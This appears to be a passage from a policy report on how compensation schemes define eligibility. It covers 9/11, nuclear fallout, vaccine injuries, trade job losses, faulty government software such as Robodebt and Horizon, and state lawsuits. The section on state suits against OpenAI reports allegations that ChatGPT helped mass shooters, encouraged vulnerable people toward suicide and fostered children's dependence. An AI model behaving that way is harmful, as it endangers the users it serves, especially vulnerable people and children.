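Adding cancer to the list of eligible conditions mattered most. Claimants ordinarily need the federal World Trade Center Health Program to certify their illness, and its list included no cancers until 2012. Members of Congress from the New York area had petitioned for the change after a study found about 19% more cancers among firefighters who had worked at the site than among those who had not. That is close to the ratio in the town example, and the difference could have been due to chance. Few of these firefighters could have proved causation in court. By the end of 2025, 61% of people with awards had a cancer among their conditions.

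The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 105,975 claims since 2011 and $16.88 billion in awards to more than 71,000 people, an average of about $236,000. In February 2019, the fund was running short of money and announced that it would cut awards by 50% for pending claims and 70% for later ones. Congress removed the limit on spending that July, and the fund restored the awards it had cut.

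Claimants must also meet a registration deadline, separate from the 2090 deadline for claims. They must register within two years of the date a government body, usually the Health Program, links their illness to the attacks, even if symptoms began earlier. Registering gives up no rights, and healthy people can do it too. The fund's head, Allison Turkel, said that registration "preserves their right to file a claim" if they become ill, Columbia Gorge News reported for the 25th anniversary.

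Deadlines prompt people to register. About 36,000 people registered in 2013 and 30,000 in 2021, when deadlines fell for people with older diagnoses. The number did not exceed 15,200 in any other year. Some people presumably learned of those deadlines too late, but the fund cannot count people who never contacted it.

The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund had 15,546 denials in force for procedural reasons, such as missing documents, and 2,501 on the substance of the claim. Many people struggle to prove where they were 25 years ago, so the fund now asks employers to supply the proof directly. New York City's comptroller and the volunteer fire department in Shanksville, Pennsylvania, where one of the planes crashed, have given it lists of people who were there. This helps employees more than it helps people who sublet a flat downtown.

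### Downwind of the nuclear tests

Between 1951 and 1962, the United States exploded about 100 nuclear bombs above ground in Nevada. Nearly 1,200 people later sued over cancers they blamed on fallout. In 1984, a federal judge ruled for ten of the first 24 claimants, but an appeals court held that the government was immune. Congress responded with the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990.

The act originally paid $50,000 to people with certain cancers who had spent two years in listed counties of Utah, Nevada and Arizona during the tests. Uranium miners received $100,000, and people who had taken part in tests received $75,000. By 2024, the government had approved more than 41,000 claims worth about $2.6 billion.

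In March 2024, the Senate voted 69 to 30 to extend and widen the programme, but the House never voted on the bill. The filing period ended that June, and nobody could file a new claim until Congress revived the act in July 2025 as part of a large tax and spending law. The Department of Justice's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* lists the current categories.

| Who | Where and when | Payment |
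|---|---|---|
| Downwinders | One year in Utah, Idaho, New Mexico or listed parts of Arizona and Nevada between January 1951 and November 1962 (in New Mexico, from September 1944), or the whole of July 1962 in one of these areas | $100,000 |
| Test participants | On site at an American above-ground test before 1963 | $100,000, minus veterans' payments for the same illness |
| Uranium workers | One year in a covered job in 11 states, 1942 to 1990 | $100,000 |
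| Neighbours of nuclear waste | Two years since 1949 in one of 40 ZIP codes in Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska | $50,000, or unreimbursed medical costs if higher; $25,000 to the family if the person has died |

Claimants need a listed illness but do not have to prove that radiation caused it. A lifelong smoker with lung cancer can qualify. So can someone who lived in Albuquerque only in 1948, between the first atomic test in 1945 and the start of the Nevada tests in 1951.

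Some people who received larger doses get nothing. In 1997, the National Cancer Institute estimated how much radioactive iodine from the Nevada tests had reached people's thyroids in each American county. Some of the highest doses were in Idaho and in Meagher County, Montana, where rain had carried fallout onto pasture and cows had passed it into milk. Congress added Idaho to the eligible area in 2025 but still has not added Montana. Las Vegas is also excluded, although it is much closer to the test site than Albuquerque. That exclusion has some basis in exposure, because the testers tried to avoid days when the wind blew towards the city.

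Other eligibility rules are harder to justify. People who lived near the waste qualify for leukaemia compensation only if their exposure began after the age of 20, although children are generally more sensitive to radiation. Families have also lost money because Congress was slow to create the category. A man who filed while alive would have received at least $50,000, but the widow of a man who died before the category existed will receive $25,000.

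In 2005, a National Research Council panel recommended replacing the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act's lists of eligible counties with an estimate of how likely it was that radiation had caused each person's cancer. The panel expected few people exposed to fallout to qualify that way. The strongest objection to the act's method is that most of the money probably goes to people whose cancers had other causes. But these estimates depend on what a person ate and drank as a child, and records of that rarely exist. Individual estimates would also have brought back the disputes over causation that the act was meant to avoid.

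In a bill summary, the Office of Rep. Moylan (2026), the delegate for Guam, argues that the renewed act still leaves out exposed communities and requires too many documents. The act also excludes uranium workers who started after 1990. New claims must arrive by December 31, 2027, so a person whose cancer appears in 2028 will get nothing unless Congress acts again. Native News Online reported that a delegate to the council of the Navajo Nation, whose members include many former uranium miners, had called for a long-term extension. Stone (2025) argues for a permanent programme, like the 9/11 fund, which is now effectively permanent.

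### Two vaccine programmes

The United States has two programmes for people injured by vaccines, with very different results. Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986, after lawsuits had driven some manufacturers out of the market for children's vaccines. It covers routine vaccines, including the yearly flu vaccine. The Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program dates from 2005 and covers products for public health emergencies, including COVID-19 vaccines. Both compensate people without requiring proof of fault, and in exchange restrict lawsuits against manufacturers.

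The routine programme has a table of injuries. If a person develops a listed injury within the listed time after a vaccine, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. The emergency programme has tables for a few products but none for COVID-19 vaccines, so claimants must show that the vaccine directly caused their injury.

| | Routine vaccines | Emergency products |
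|---|---|---|
| Time to file for an injury | Three years from the first symptom | One year from receiving the product |
| Table of presumed injuries | 14 injuries across 16 types of vaccine | None for COVID-19 |
| Who decides | Special masters in a federal court | Staff of the health department |
| Appeal to a court | Yes | No |
| Lawyers' fees | Usually paid, even for losing claims | Not paid |
| Decided claims found eligible | 13,310 of 26,670 (50%) | 149 of 8,004 (1.9%) |
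| Typical payment | About $378,000 on average | Under $10,000 for three-quarters of recipients |

The claim figures come from two pages by HRSA, the federal agency that helps run both programmes. *Data & Statistics* (2026) covers routine vaccines up to August, and *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) covers the CICP up to June. *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), by the health policy research group KFF, describes most of the other differences. It reports that under 1% of all COVID-19 vaccine claims, including undecided ones, were found eligible. Among decided claims, the share is about 1.5% based on HRSA's figures.

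Suppose a woman gets a flu vaccine in her left arm and a COVID-19 booster in her right on October 1, 2024. Both shoulders hurt the next day and stay stiff for a year. In December 2025 she files a claim for each. She files the flu claim nearly two years before its deadline and benefits from the table's presumption that the injection caused the injury. She files the booster claim two months after its deadline. Even if she had filed it on time, she would have had to prove causation, and the programme would not have paid for a lawyer.

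The emergency programme denied 7,855 claims, 2,673 of them for missing the deadline and 3,081 for missing medical records. Those two reasons account for 73% of denials, but not for the whole difference between the programmes. Among claims that reached a medical judgment, the emergency programme accepted 149 and rejected 1,682, a success rate of about 8%. The rest of the gap may reflect the stricter standard of proof, the lack of a table, or weaker claims, but these figures can't separate those causes.

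The routine programme's 50% also needs careful reading because, according to KFF, the share found eligible rose from 28% in the ten years to 2015 to 77% in the next ten. The 28% includes thousands of claims dismissed in 2011 and 2012, most of them over autism, which the programme's special masters had found no evidence to link to vaccines. Excluding those two years raises it to 49%. Much of the later rise probably came from shoulder injuries, which are common, fairly easy to document and have been on the programme's injury table since 2017. About 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government has not accepted that the vaccine caused the injury.

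The routine programme can also compensate people injured before their vaccine was covered. When it added hepatitis A vaccines in December 2004, people had two years to claim for injuries going back to December 1996, according to an archived page from HHS, the federal health department. The EU's new product liability rules do not apply retroactively in this way.

HHS plans to create a table for COVID-19 products. CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program* reported in July 2026 that the proposal was due in November. The change could also help people who missed the filing deadline, because programme rules give anyone who benefits from a new table a year to file from the date the table takes effect.

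An injury table can also cover too much. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, wants the routine programme to cover autism. About one in 31 American eight-year-olds has an autism diagnosis, which suggests roughly 116,000 children from each year's births. If a tenth of them received $250,000 each, the programme would pay out about $2.9 billion a year and empty its $4.66 billion trust fund in under two years. People with injuries that vaccines do cause would then compete for what was left.

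### Workers who lost their jobs to trade

No American fund compensates people who lose their jobs to AI. The closest model is Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress set up in 1962 for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. It paid for retraining, income support and, for workers over 50, part of the difference between their old wage and a lower new one.

Workers qualified as a group. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022) describes the process:

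1. A group of workers, a union, the employer or a state agency petitioned the Department of Labor.
2. Investigators checked whether foreign competition had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs. It had to be an important cause, but not the main one.
3. If they certified the group, each member could apply for benefits through a state agency.

One petition could therefore cover a whole factory, and no worker had to prove why they in particular had lost their job. An AI version could work the same way. If a call centre dismissed 400 people after installing a chatbot, investigators could examine the company's records once for all 400, even if a lost contract had also contributed to the dismissals.

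For decades, the law covered only workers who made an "article", which left out most service workers. Until 2006, the Department of Labor turned away software developers because it did not consider code a physical product. Congress made service workers eligible in 2009, then removed and restored their eligibility more than once. They lost it again in July 2021, along with most factory workers whose jobs had gone to countries without an American free trade agreement, such as China. A year later, the programme closed to new groups.

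According to the Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2025), the 2021 change cut off more than 40,000 service workers and about 23,000 production workers. The report estimates that about 8,000 workers a year lost benefits they would otherwise have received, worth an average of $13,000 for training and $23,000 in income support. These figures imply that only about one in eight eligible people would have used the benefits. The report also compares more than 100,000 certified workers a year with 6,886 participants in 2023, but this understates take-up because the programme was already closing by then.

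Other evidence points to low use of Trade Adjustment Assistance. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found in 2013 that in areas exposed to Chinese imports, disability payments rose by more than 30 times as much as payments from the programme. To receive income support, workers had to hear about the programme, wait for certification and usually enrol in training, and many needed a new job before they could complete these steps.

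Studies disagree about whether Trade Adjustment Assistance, the US program for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition, helped participants. In 2012, the research firm Mathematica found that participants still earned less than similar unemployed workers four years after losing their jobs, partly because they had spent time in training. The economist Benjamin Hyman later compared workers whose petitions went to lenient investigators with those whose petitions went to strict ones. He found that approved workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although the yearly gain had faded by the end. Hyman's comparison is more convincing because chance largely decided which investigator a group got. A later study by Hyman and two colleagues found that the program's wage payments for older workers raised employment in the first two years and probably paid for themselves.

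People have kept petitioning since the programme closed. By March 2025, 1,147 petitions covering 192,296 workers were waiting for investigations that the law no longer allows. One covers 617 workers at Workday, the maker of the hiring software in the Mobley case. That petition arrived three weeks after the company announced layoffs and said it would invest more in AI. The programme would have helped these workers only if foreign competition or the company moving their jobs abroad had contributed to their layoffs. Group certification also excludes people whom a company never hires because software does the work, since they belong to no group of dismissed workers.

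### Who gets the lines redrawn

Organised victims did the most to change the 9/11 fund. Police and fire unions knew which of their members were sick, brought them to Washington and had the support of New York's representatives. Residents, students and office workers were eligible on much the same terms from 2011, but by the end of 2014 they had filed only 1,489 claims, compared with 6,752 from responders. They began to file more claims each year than responders in 2018, and in 2025 they filed nearly twice as many. The fund estimates that more than 400,000 people were exposed to toxins in New York. Most are not ill, but many who later fall ill may not know that the fund exists.

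Senators had more influence over the eligibility boundaries for radiation compensation. Six U.S. senators from Missouri, New Mexico, Arizona and Idaho introduced the *Radiation Exposure Compensation Reauthorization Act* in January 2025, and the law that passed that summer added people or places in all four states. It left out Montana, which had no sponsor on the bill, and Guam, which has no senators and whose House delegate cannot vote on the final passage of bills. Local groups in New Mexico and around St Louis had campaigned for years, so the senators were also responding to organised victims.

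Congress usually renewed Trade Adjustment Assistance alongside laws that opened the country to more trade, partly to win over members who feared job losses at home. When presidents stopped seeking such laws, the program's supporters lost much of their bargaining power. WITA (2024), a trade association in Washington, judged that renewal was unlikely.

People harmed by an AI system would have few of these advantages. Applicants rejected by a hiring tool share no workplace, ZIP code or senator, and most do not know that software scored them. If their eligibility depended on a new act of Congress, they might wait a long time. New Mexico's downwinders became eligible 35 years after the original act and 80 years after the first atomic test, and many died before then.

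Shoulder injuries from vaccines are a more hopeful example, because HHS added them to the table even though the people who have them are just as scattered. In 2012, a scientific panel found convincing evidence that a badly placed injection could cause them. HHS proposed the addition in 2015, took public comments and finished in 2017. It didn't need a new law, because the routine vaccine programme already had its own money and a procedure for changing the table. The same procedure can also work against claimants, as when HHS issued a rule in January 2021 removing shoulder injuries. The new administration cancelled that rule in April, before it took effect.

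## People harmed by automated government decisions

When a public body's software harms people, the body usually already has their names, addresses and payment histories. That should make them easier to compensate than people who breathed dust in Manhattan or job applicants who never saw their scores. Australia, Michigan, the Netherlands and Britain have all tried to make up for large errors of this kind, but in each place the first eligibility rules left out some of the people harmed.

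### Robodebt's first settlement

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's welfare agency used an automated process, known as Robodebt, to look for people it had overpaid. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures often covered a longer period. The process spread the total evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If people could not explain a difference with payslips or bank statements, sometimes several years old, the agency demanded money from them.

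Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, and earns nothing and claims benefits for the other half. Averaging her income over the year makes it look as if she hid A$500 a fortnight while on benefits. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight (an invented rate), she receives a false debt of A$200 for each of those 13 fortnights, or A$2,600 in total.

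The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. After admitting that it had no proper legal basis for the debts, it cancelled them and used its own records to make refunds. By October 26, 2020, it had repaid A$697.1 million, about 93% of the total, and was still looking for about 14,600 people to repay, according to the Stawell Times' *Centrelink chases thousands to repay debts*. About 3,300 of the people due refunds had died.

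A class action over the same debts settled in November 2020 for another A$112 million, including legal costs. The money went to about 394,000 people from whom the government had collected more than they owed. Each person's share depended on how much the government had taken and how long it had kept it, and the average was roughly A$260 after the lawyers' fees. Nobody had to file a claim. The agency paid anyone with a current bank account on file or a confirmed address for a cheque. The Federal Court of Australia required it to search other government databases, telephone people, send two text messages and advertise before it stopped trying to reach the rest.

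About 254,000 of the roughly 648,000 class members received no money but still gave up their claims. About 52,000 of them had never paid anything towards their debts, which the government cancelled. The other 202,000 had debts that the agency had calculated or recalculated from payslips and bank statements. Their lawyers argued that an unlawful letter had tainted these debts, but Justice Bernard Murphy thought the argument would probably fail. He let the 680 people who had objected leave the class, but refused to offer the same choice to everyone who would receive nothing. Notifying them would have taken up to a year and reduced the payments to the others.

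This line could leave people who ignored the agency better off than people who cooperated. Suppose two people had each been overpaid A$500. One answered the agency's letter with accurate payslips and had to repay the A$500. The other ignored the letter, was charged A$3,000 based on averaged income and paid it, and later got the full A$3,000 back plus a share of the settlement.

### Robodebt's second settlement

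In 2021, Murphy saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. A royal commission, or public inquiry, then published thousands of documents that supported a claim of deliberate or reckless wrongdoing. Two class members applied in 2024 to reopen the settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay A$475 million more in compensation, plus costs. Justice Jonathan Beach approved the deal on June 23, 2026, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. He could set aside the 2021 approval without an appeal partly because the government consented. A private company that had paid to settle a case for good would have little reason to consent.

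| Group | 2021 settlement | 2026 settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Paid more towards an averaged debt than they owed | A share of A$112 million | A$1,750 without further evidence, or an individual assessment |
| Had an averaged debt but paid nothing, or paid no more than they turned out to owe | No money | A$1,000 with evidence of loss, or an individual assessment |
| Had a debt calculated only from their own records after an automated letter | No money | No money |
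| Close relatives and partners of someone whose death a Robodebt contributed to | Outside the class | Individual assessment only |

Individual assessments cover losses such as illness or extra borrowing. Awards are capped at A$50,000 for psychiatric illness and A$20,000 for distress resulting from a financial loss. If claims exceed the money available, the administrator will reduce these awards proportionately, although Beach expected claimants to receive close to the full amounts.

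This time people had to register, and about 125,000 did, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The litigation funder asked for A$71.25 million, but Beach allowed A$35 million, which leaves about A$440 million, an average of roughly A$3,500 per registered claimant. Services Australia expects the fixed payments to go out by March 2027 and the first individual awards in mid-2028, according to its page *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026.

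### Michigan's six-month notice period

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. When an employer's records did not match a worker's claim, the system sent the worker a questionnaire, often to an online account that the worker no longer checked. If the worker did not answer, the system recorded fraud automatically and demanded repayment plus a penalty of four times the amount. The state could then take the money from wages and tax refunds. The agency later reviewed about 22,000 of these fully automated findings, reversed 93% of them, and refunded about $21 million.

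A refund did not make up for a bankruptcy or a lost home, and Grant Bauserman and others sued in September 2015. Michigan law required them to notify the state within six months of the event that gave rise to their claim. The outcome depended on which event counted:

- If the period began when the agency sent the fraud notice, as the agency argued and an appeals court held, all the named plaintiffs were too late.
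- If it began when the state first took a person's money, some of them were in time. The Michigan Supreme Court chose this date in 2019.
- If it had begun when people learned that the software was at fault, far more of them could have joined.

Legal News reported that the 2019 ruling limited the class to people from whom the state first collected money on or after March 9, 2015. As a result, people were less likely to qualify if the state collected from them quickly. For example, if MiDAS accused two workers in November 2014, and the state took one worker's tax refund in February 2015 but didn't start deducting from the other's wages until April, only the second worker could join the class.

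The state agreed to pay $20 million in October 2022, three months after the same court had ruled that the claimants could seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights. Judge Douglas Shapiro gave final approval in January 2024. About 3,000 people were to receive payments, and they would get back more than the state had taken (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The agency had initially estimated that MiDAS affected upwards of 40,000 people (MIRS News, 2024, *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*), so the settlement reached about 7% of that group. Many of the others had already had their cases reversed, and some had never paid anything, so 40,000 overstates how many were left with a loss. Shapiro praised the lawyers for winning full repayment "for all of those that you were able to properly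 represent".

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For more than a decade, until 2019, the Dutch tax authority demanded that parents repay a whole year's childcare benefit because of small errors, such as a missing document or an unpaid part of the childcare fee. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. From 2013, the tax authority used a model trained on past applications to choose which applications its staff should check. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch data protection authority found discriminatory in 2020.

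The first compensation, in December 2019, went to about 300 parents affected by one investigation of a childminding agency. A parliamentary inquiry then showed how widespread the problem was, and in December 2020 the government promised €30,000 to every parent it had treated this way, regardless of how much they had lost. Parents who had lost more could ask for a fuller assessment. The government resigned over the scandal the following month.

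Parents had until the end of 2023 to apply. About 69,000 did, and the authorities accepted more than 40,000 of them as victims, so the flat payments alone come to over €1.2 billion. A flat payment is quick and spares parents from documenting every loss, but it gives too much to a family that had to repay €2,000 and far too little to one that lost its home.

Parliament added the children in 2022. Roughly 100,000 qualify, and each receives between €2,000 and €10,000, depending only on age. Children whose parents the authorities had already accepted generally did not have to apply, because they could be identified from official records. Former partners were added in 2023 and receive €10,000 each. The original scheme did not cover them because the benefit had been in the other parent's name, although they had often shared the debts.

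### Horizon and Capture

Britain's Post Office introduced the Horizon accounting system in its branches from 1999. Errors in the software created false shortfalls in branch accounts. The Post Office made postmasters, who ran the branches, repay these shortfalls under their contracts, and hundreds were prosecuted for theft or false accounting. More than 900 were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon, some of them brought by prosecutors other than the Post Office.

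In 2019, 555 postmasters led by Alan Bates won a group lawsuit and settled for about £58 million, which left them around £20,000 each after legal and funding costs. The Horizon Shortfall Scheme, which the Post Office set up in 2020, was only for postmasters who had not joined that lawsuit. The people who had exposed the problem could not use it, and the government later created a separate scheme for them. That scheme excluded members of the group who had been convicted. They could claim from a different scheme, but at first only after getting their convictions overturned. Parliament quashed most of the convictions by statute in 2024, and people whose convictions it quashed can take a fixed £600,000.

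The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026) reports £1,666 million paid to over 13,300 claimants.

| Scheme | Who it is for | Paid by July 31, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon Shortfall Scheme, with appeals | Postmasters outside the group lawsuit who made up shortfalls | £1,043 million |
| Group Litigation Order scheme | The 492 members of the lawsuit without convictions | £235 million |
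| Convictions schemes | Postmasters whose convictions Parliament or the courts quashed | £387 million |

The Shortfall Scheme had received 2,417 eligible claims by March 2021, when it seemed nearly complete. It formally reopened in October 2022, and has received another 12,192 eligible claims since the first group. Five in six claimants were therefore late, even though the Post Office had held contracts with all of them and could have looked up their names. Press coverage, a television drama in January 2024 and a fixed offer of £75,000 probably persuaded many of them to claim. The Post Office set a final deadline of January 31, 2026.

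Capture was an earlier accounting program that some branches used in the 1990s. Its users had no redress scheme until October 29, 2025. A claimant must have been a postmaster between 1992 and 2000, used Capture, and suffered shortfalls because of it, according to *Apply to the Capture Redress Scheme*. Few people keep branch accounts for 30 years, so these shortfalls can be hard to document. *Post Office Capture financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026) shows that the scheme had paid just over £8.5 million by the end of July 2026.

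Close relatives of postmasters could register from July 16, 2026. Under the first plan, they needed medical evidence from the time or a new assessment of a continuing illness. Lost Chances, a group of postmasters' children, objected that few people could provide this. The government then added a second route, a fixed payment for relatives of postmasters whom Horizon had led to bankruptcy, prosecution or death. These relatives do not have to prove any further harm, Asian Trader reported. The amount of the payment and the number of people who will qualify are not yet clear.

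### Fixed rules and trained models

Only the Dutch system used machine learning, and only to select applications for checking. Robodebt did arithmetic, and MiDAS applied fixed rules to mismatched records. Horizon and Capture were bookkeeping programs that made no decisions about people, but officials and prosecutors treated the programs' figures as proof.

The eligibility problems are similar because remedies rarely depended on how the software reached its result. Administrators asked whether an agency had taken money, from whom and when, and those questions are the same for a spreadsheet and a neural network. Victims also faced the same difficulty, because they received official letters saying they owed money and had to prove otherwise with old documents.

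The type of software matters more when a compensation scheme has to identify the people harmed. Australia could search its files for every debt that relied on averaging. The Dutch authorities could not easily tell which parents would have escaped a check if the model had ignored nationality, because the model combined nationality with many other inputs. They avoided the question by compensating parents for the harsh treatment that followed, whether or not the model had selected them. As a result, a parent selected for a discriminatory reason could lose time and sleep but get no compensation if staff then treated them correctly.

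### The four responses compared

| Case | Route | First definition | Later extension | Use of official records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Government refunds and a class action | People who had paid an averaged debt | More people with averaged debts, and bereaved relatives | Automatic refunds and 2022 payments, but registration for the 2026 settlement |
| MiDAS | Agency refunds and a class action | For the lawsuit, people whose money the state first took on or after March 9, 2015 | None in the lawsuit | Agency reviewed its files for refunds, but class members had to file forms |
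| Dutch childcare benefits | Government payments under special rules, later a statute | About 300 parents in one investigation | Other parents, then children, then former partners | Parents applied, but most children did not have to |
| Horizon and Capture | A group lawsuit, then separate schemes | The 555 who sued, then other postmasters with shortfalls | People with convictions, Capture users and relatives | Records helped to check claims, but people had to apply |

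### Partners, parents and children

Three of the four responses eventually covered people whom the software had never assessed. Each time, these people were the last group to be covered, about two years after the Dutch flat payment for parents, five years after the first Robodebt settlement and six years after the Horizon Shortfall Scheme opened. Jennifer Miller's son died in January 2017, after debt collectors working for the Australian government had sent him three demands. She objected to the first Robodebt settlement, in 2021, partly because she thought it did too little for people who had suffered emotional harm. Murphy approved it because he thought claims for distress were weak, so families like hers had to wait for the second settlement.

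Relatives' rights depend on those of the person the software affected, so they can differ according to who brought the prosecution. Sarah Freebury's mother went to prison over Horizon discrepancies, but the family scheme excludes Freebury because the Department for Work and Pensions prosecuted her mother. Post Office Scandal's *Redress scheme for families of Post Office victims announced* reports that Freebury was saddened by the exclusion and mentions about 100 such cases awaiting review.

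How much relatives have to prove varies widely. A Dutch child needs only to appear in official records as the child of a recognised parent. A British relative must show that they lived with the postmaster when Horizon affected them, which could exclude a daughter who had left home but lent her parents her savings. An Australian relative must prove a close relationship, a psychiatric illness and a link between the Robodebt and the death. The Dutch rule reaches the most people, but it does not depend on how badly each child suffered. Australian relatives can receive up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness, but the children of people who survived get nothing.

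### Paying people without a claim form

Robodebt provides the best evidence on automatic payment because largely the same people went through both automatic payment and a registration process. Within months, the welfare agency returned about 93% of the money it had taken, without asking for claims. For the second settlement, the class's law firm, Gordon Legal, required registration, and about 34.4% of those eligible registered, a rate that Beach called "neither impressively high nor troublingly low". The first figure is a share of money and the second a share of people, and the agency's contact details were five years older the second time, so the method does not explain the whole difference. But an objector had warned that people who received the first payment without registering would not expect to have to register for the second. Beach thought that some class members probably struggled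 with any official process.

The agency could have paid the A$1,750 automatically, because its files show who repaid an averaged debt and claimants need no other evidence. But paying 394,000 people that amount would have cost about A$690 million, and the fund held A$440 million. Dividing the fund equally would have given each person about A$1,100 and left nothing extra for people who had become ill or lost their jobs. Requiring people to register left more money for those who did, some of whom were badly hurt, at the expense of those who did not. Any money left over will go back to the government.

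Claims also cost more to process. The government will pay up to A$60 million to administer the second settlement, or about A$480 per registered claimant.

Official records show what an agency took from a person, but not whether the person borrowed at high interest, dropped out of university or stopped sleeping. They also go out of date. Because of a separate error, Australia's welfare agency owes refunds to nearly 44,000 people, some going back almost 20 years. More than 60% of them are no longer its customers, and it can pay only those it can reach or whose current bank details it has, according to SBS News' *Nearly 44,000 Australians are owed Centrelink refunds. Some died without knowing*.

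All four cases concern people who were already on a list, as benefit claimants, parents or postmasters, so they provide little evidence about harm to people whom no agency or company has listed by name, such as those in Clearview's database whose names the company did not know. Even these lists omit some victims, including people who stopped claiming benefits for fear of another false debt. In all four cases, courts, journalists or public inquiries also exposed the error, and payment may be much rarer when nobody does. Private companies may also have lists, as Workday's customers do of the applicants its software rated, but they have far less reason than an elected government to pay people who have not sued.

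## Public bodies that sue on behalf of everyone

Australia and the Netherlands compensated people harmed by government software. Governments can also sue private companies over harm to the public, without any victim taking part. Residents are then represented without having to fill in a form or meet a deadline, but they usually have no right to any money the government recovers.

### Suing without naming victims

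American states sue for their residents on two main legal grounds. The older is *parens patriae*, Latin for "parent of the country", which lets a state sue to protect its residents' general well-being. In Alfred L. Snapp & Son v. Puerto Rico (1982), the Supreme Court required a state suing on this ground to have an interest of its own, beyond the interests of the particular people it is helping.

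The other ground is a consumer protection statute. Every state has one, and it typically allows the attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, to seek court orders and fines over deceptive business practices. The attorney general must prove the deception but often does not have to prove that it injured any particular person. A company that told a million customers an untested chatbot was safe could owe fines even if no customer could show that the chatbot had harmed them.

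When a state seeks only fines and court orders, residents generally keep their own claims but receive nothing from the state's case. Some laws let a state recover money for individuals. Under federal antitrust law, for example, attorneys general can sue for residents' losses, and residents get notice and can opt out. After Apple conspired with publishers to raise e-book prices, 33 states and territories and a class of private buyers won $400 million from it. Because retailers had a record of every sale, they were able to credit most buyers' accounts automatically in 2016.

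A public suit can also help people who sue for themselves. In Parklane Hosiery v. Shore (1979), the Supreme Court allowed private plaintiffs to rely on a finding from a case that a regulator had already won at trial. A settlement in which the company admits nothing gives them no such finding to rely on.

Residents have little control over how the attorney general represents them, and their main recourse is the next election. Unlike in a class action, no judge checks that the representative's interests match theirs, and they ordinarily can't opt out when the attorney general settles the state's own claims.

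### The suits against OpenAI

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), James Uthmeier sued "in the public interest", with no user as a plaintiff. He alleged that ChatGPT had helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, weakened users' critical thinking and made children dependent on it. He said ChatGPT had millions of users in Florida, including tens of thousands under 13. In September he asked for a temporary court order against the company, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026).

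Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed with lawsuits in their own courts on October 14. The eight states share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the complaints. Most of the alleged harms are physical or could lead to physical harm, but the complaints also mention poor tax advice and the collection of children's data. The states want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Some also want to restrict OpenAI's work on self-improving models until it can show they are aligned with human values. OpenAI answered that it already has protections for teenagers and wants rules for the whole industry, as Levy (2026) reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT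 hurt kids and lied to adults*.

*Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's petition cites suits by parents who blame ChatGPT for a child's suicide and a teenager's fatal overdose. Iowa is using these losses as evidence, but the families can be sure of compensation only if they win their own cases.

Uthmeier asks for damages, including triple and punitive damages, and fines of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. He does not request a procedure for paying users, and Florida law sends the fines to the state's general revenue. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 children under 13, the fines could reach $200 million, and the legislature could spend all of it on unrelated programs.

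Florida's statute also lets a court waive the fines if a company has already fully repaid the people it injured. This gives OpenAI some reason to compensate users, although the provision is easier to apply to a subscription fee than to a death.

Private lawyers may take part of what a state wins. Steven Blankinship, Iowa's chief deputy attorney general, recommended hiring the firm Kibler Fowler & Cave for the OpenAI case on a contingent fee, normally a share of the recovery.

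### Tobacco, opioids and Meta

In 1998, the attorneys general of 46 states and several territories settled with the largest tobacco companies. Hall (2026), in *Meta settlement brings questions about where and how to use the money*, puts the total at an estimated $206 billion over 25 years. The states had sued largely over what they had spent treating smokers, so the money went to them. Smokers received none of it but could still sue.

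The settlement put few limits on spending. Dennis Scanlon, a health policy researcher at Penn State, told Hall that, according to published accounts, some of the money had paid for golf course sprinklers and subsidies to tobacco farmers. The US Government Accountability Office found that from 2000 to 2005 states allocated 3.5% of the money to tobacco control, about 30% to health care and about 23% to budget shortfalls. A state could fairly treat the payments as a refund to taxpayers, who had already paid for smokers' treatment, but a refund does little for people who smoke now.

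The opioid settlements, worth more than $50 billion, had stricter terms. More than 3,000 local and tribal governments had also sued, and many wanted a share. In the largest national deal, worth $26 billion, governments must spend at least 85% of the money on addressing the opioid crisis, for example through treatment and prevention. But Hall cites an investigation that found $61 million of opioid money went to law enforcement in 2024, some of it for cameras that read licence plates. How much the 85% rule restricts spending therefore depends on which uses are approved.

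Purdue's fund for individual victims equals less than 2% of what governments are due from all opioid companies, and other bankrupt manufacturers' funds would raise that share only slightly. But clinics funded by settlement money can treat people whom the Purdue fund excludes, such as those who became addicted to pills from a dealer.

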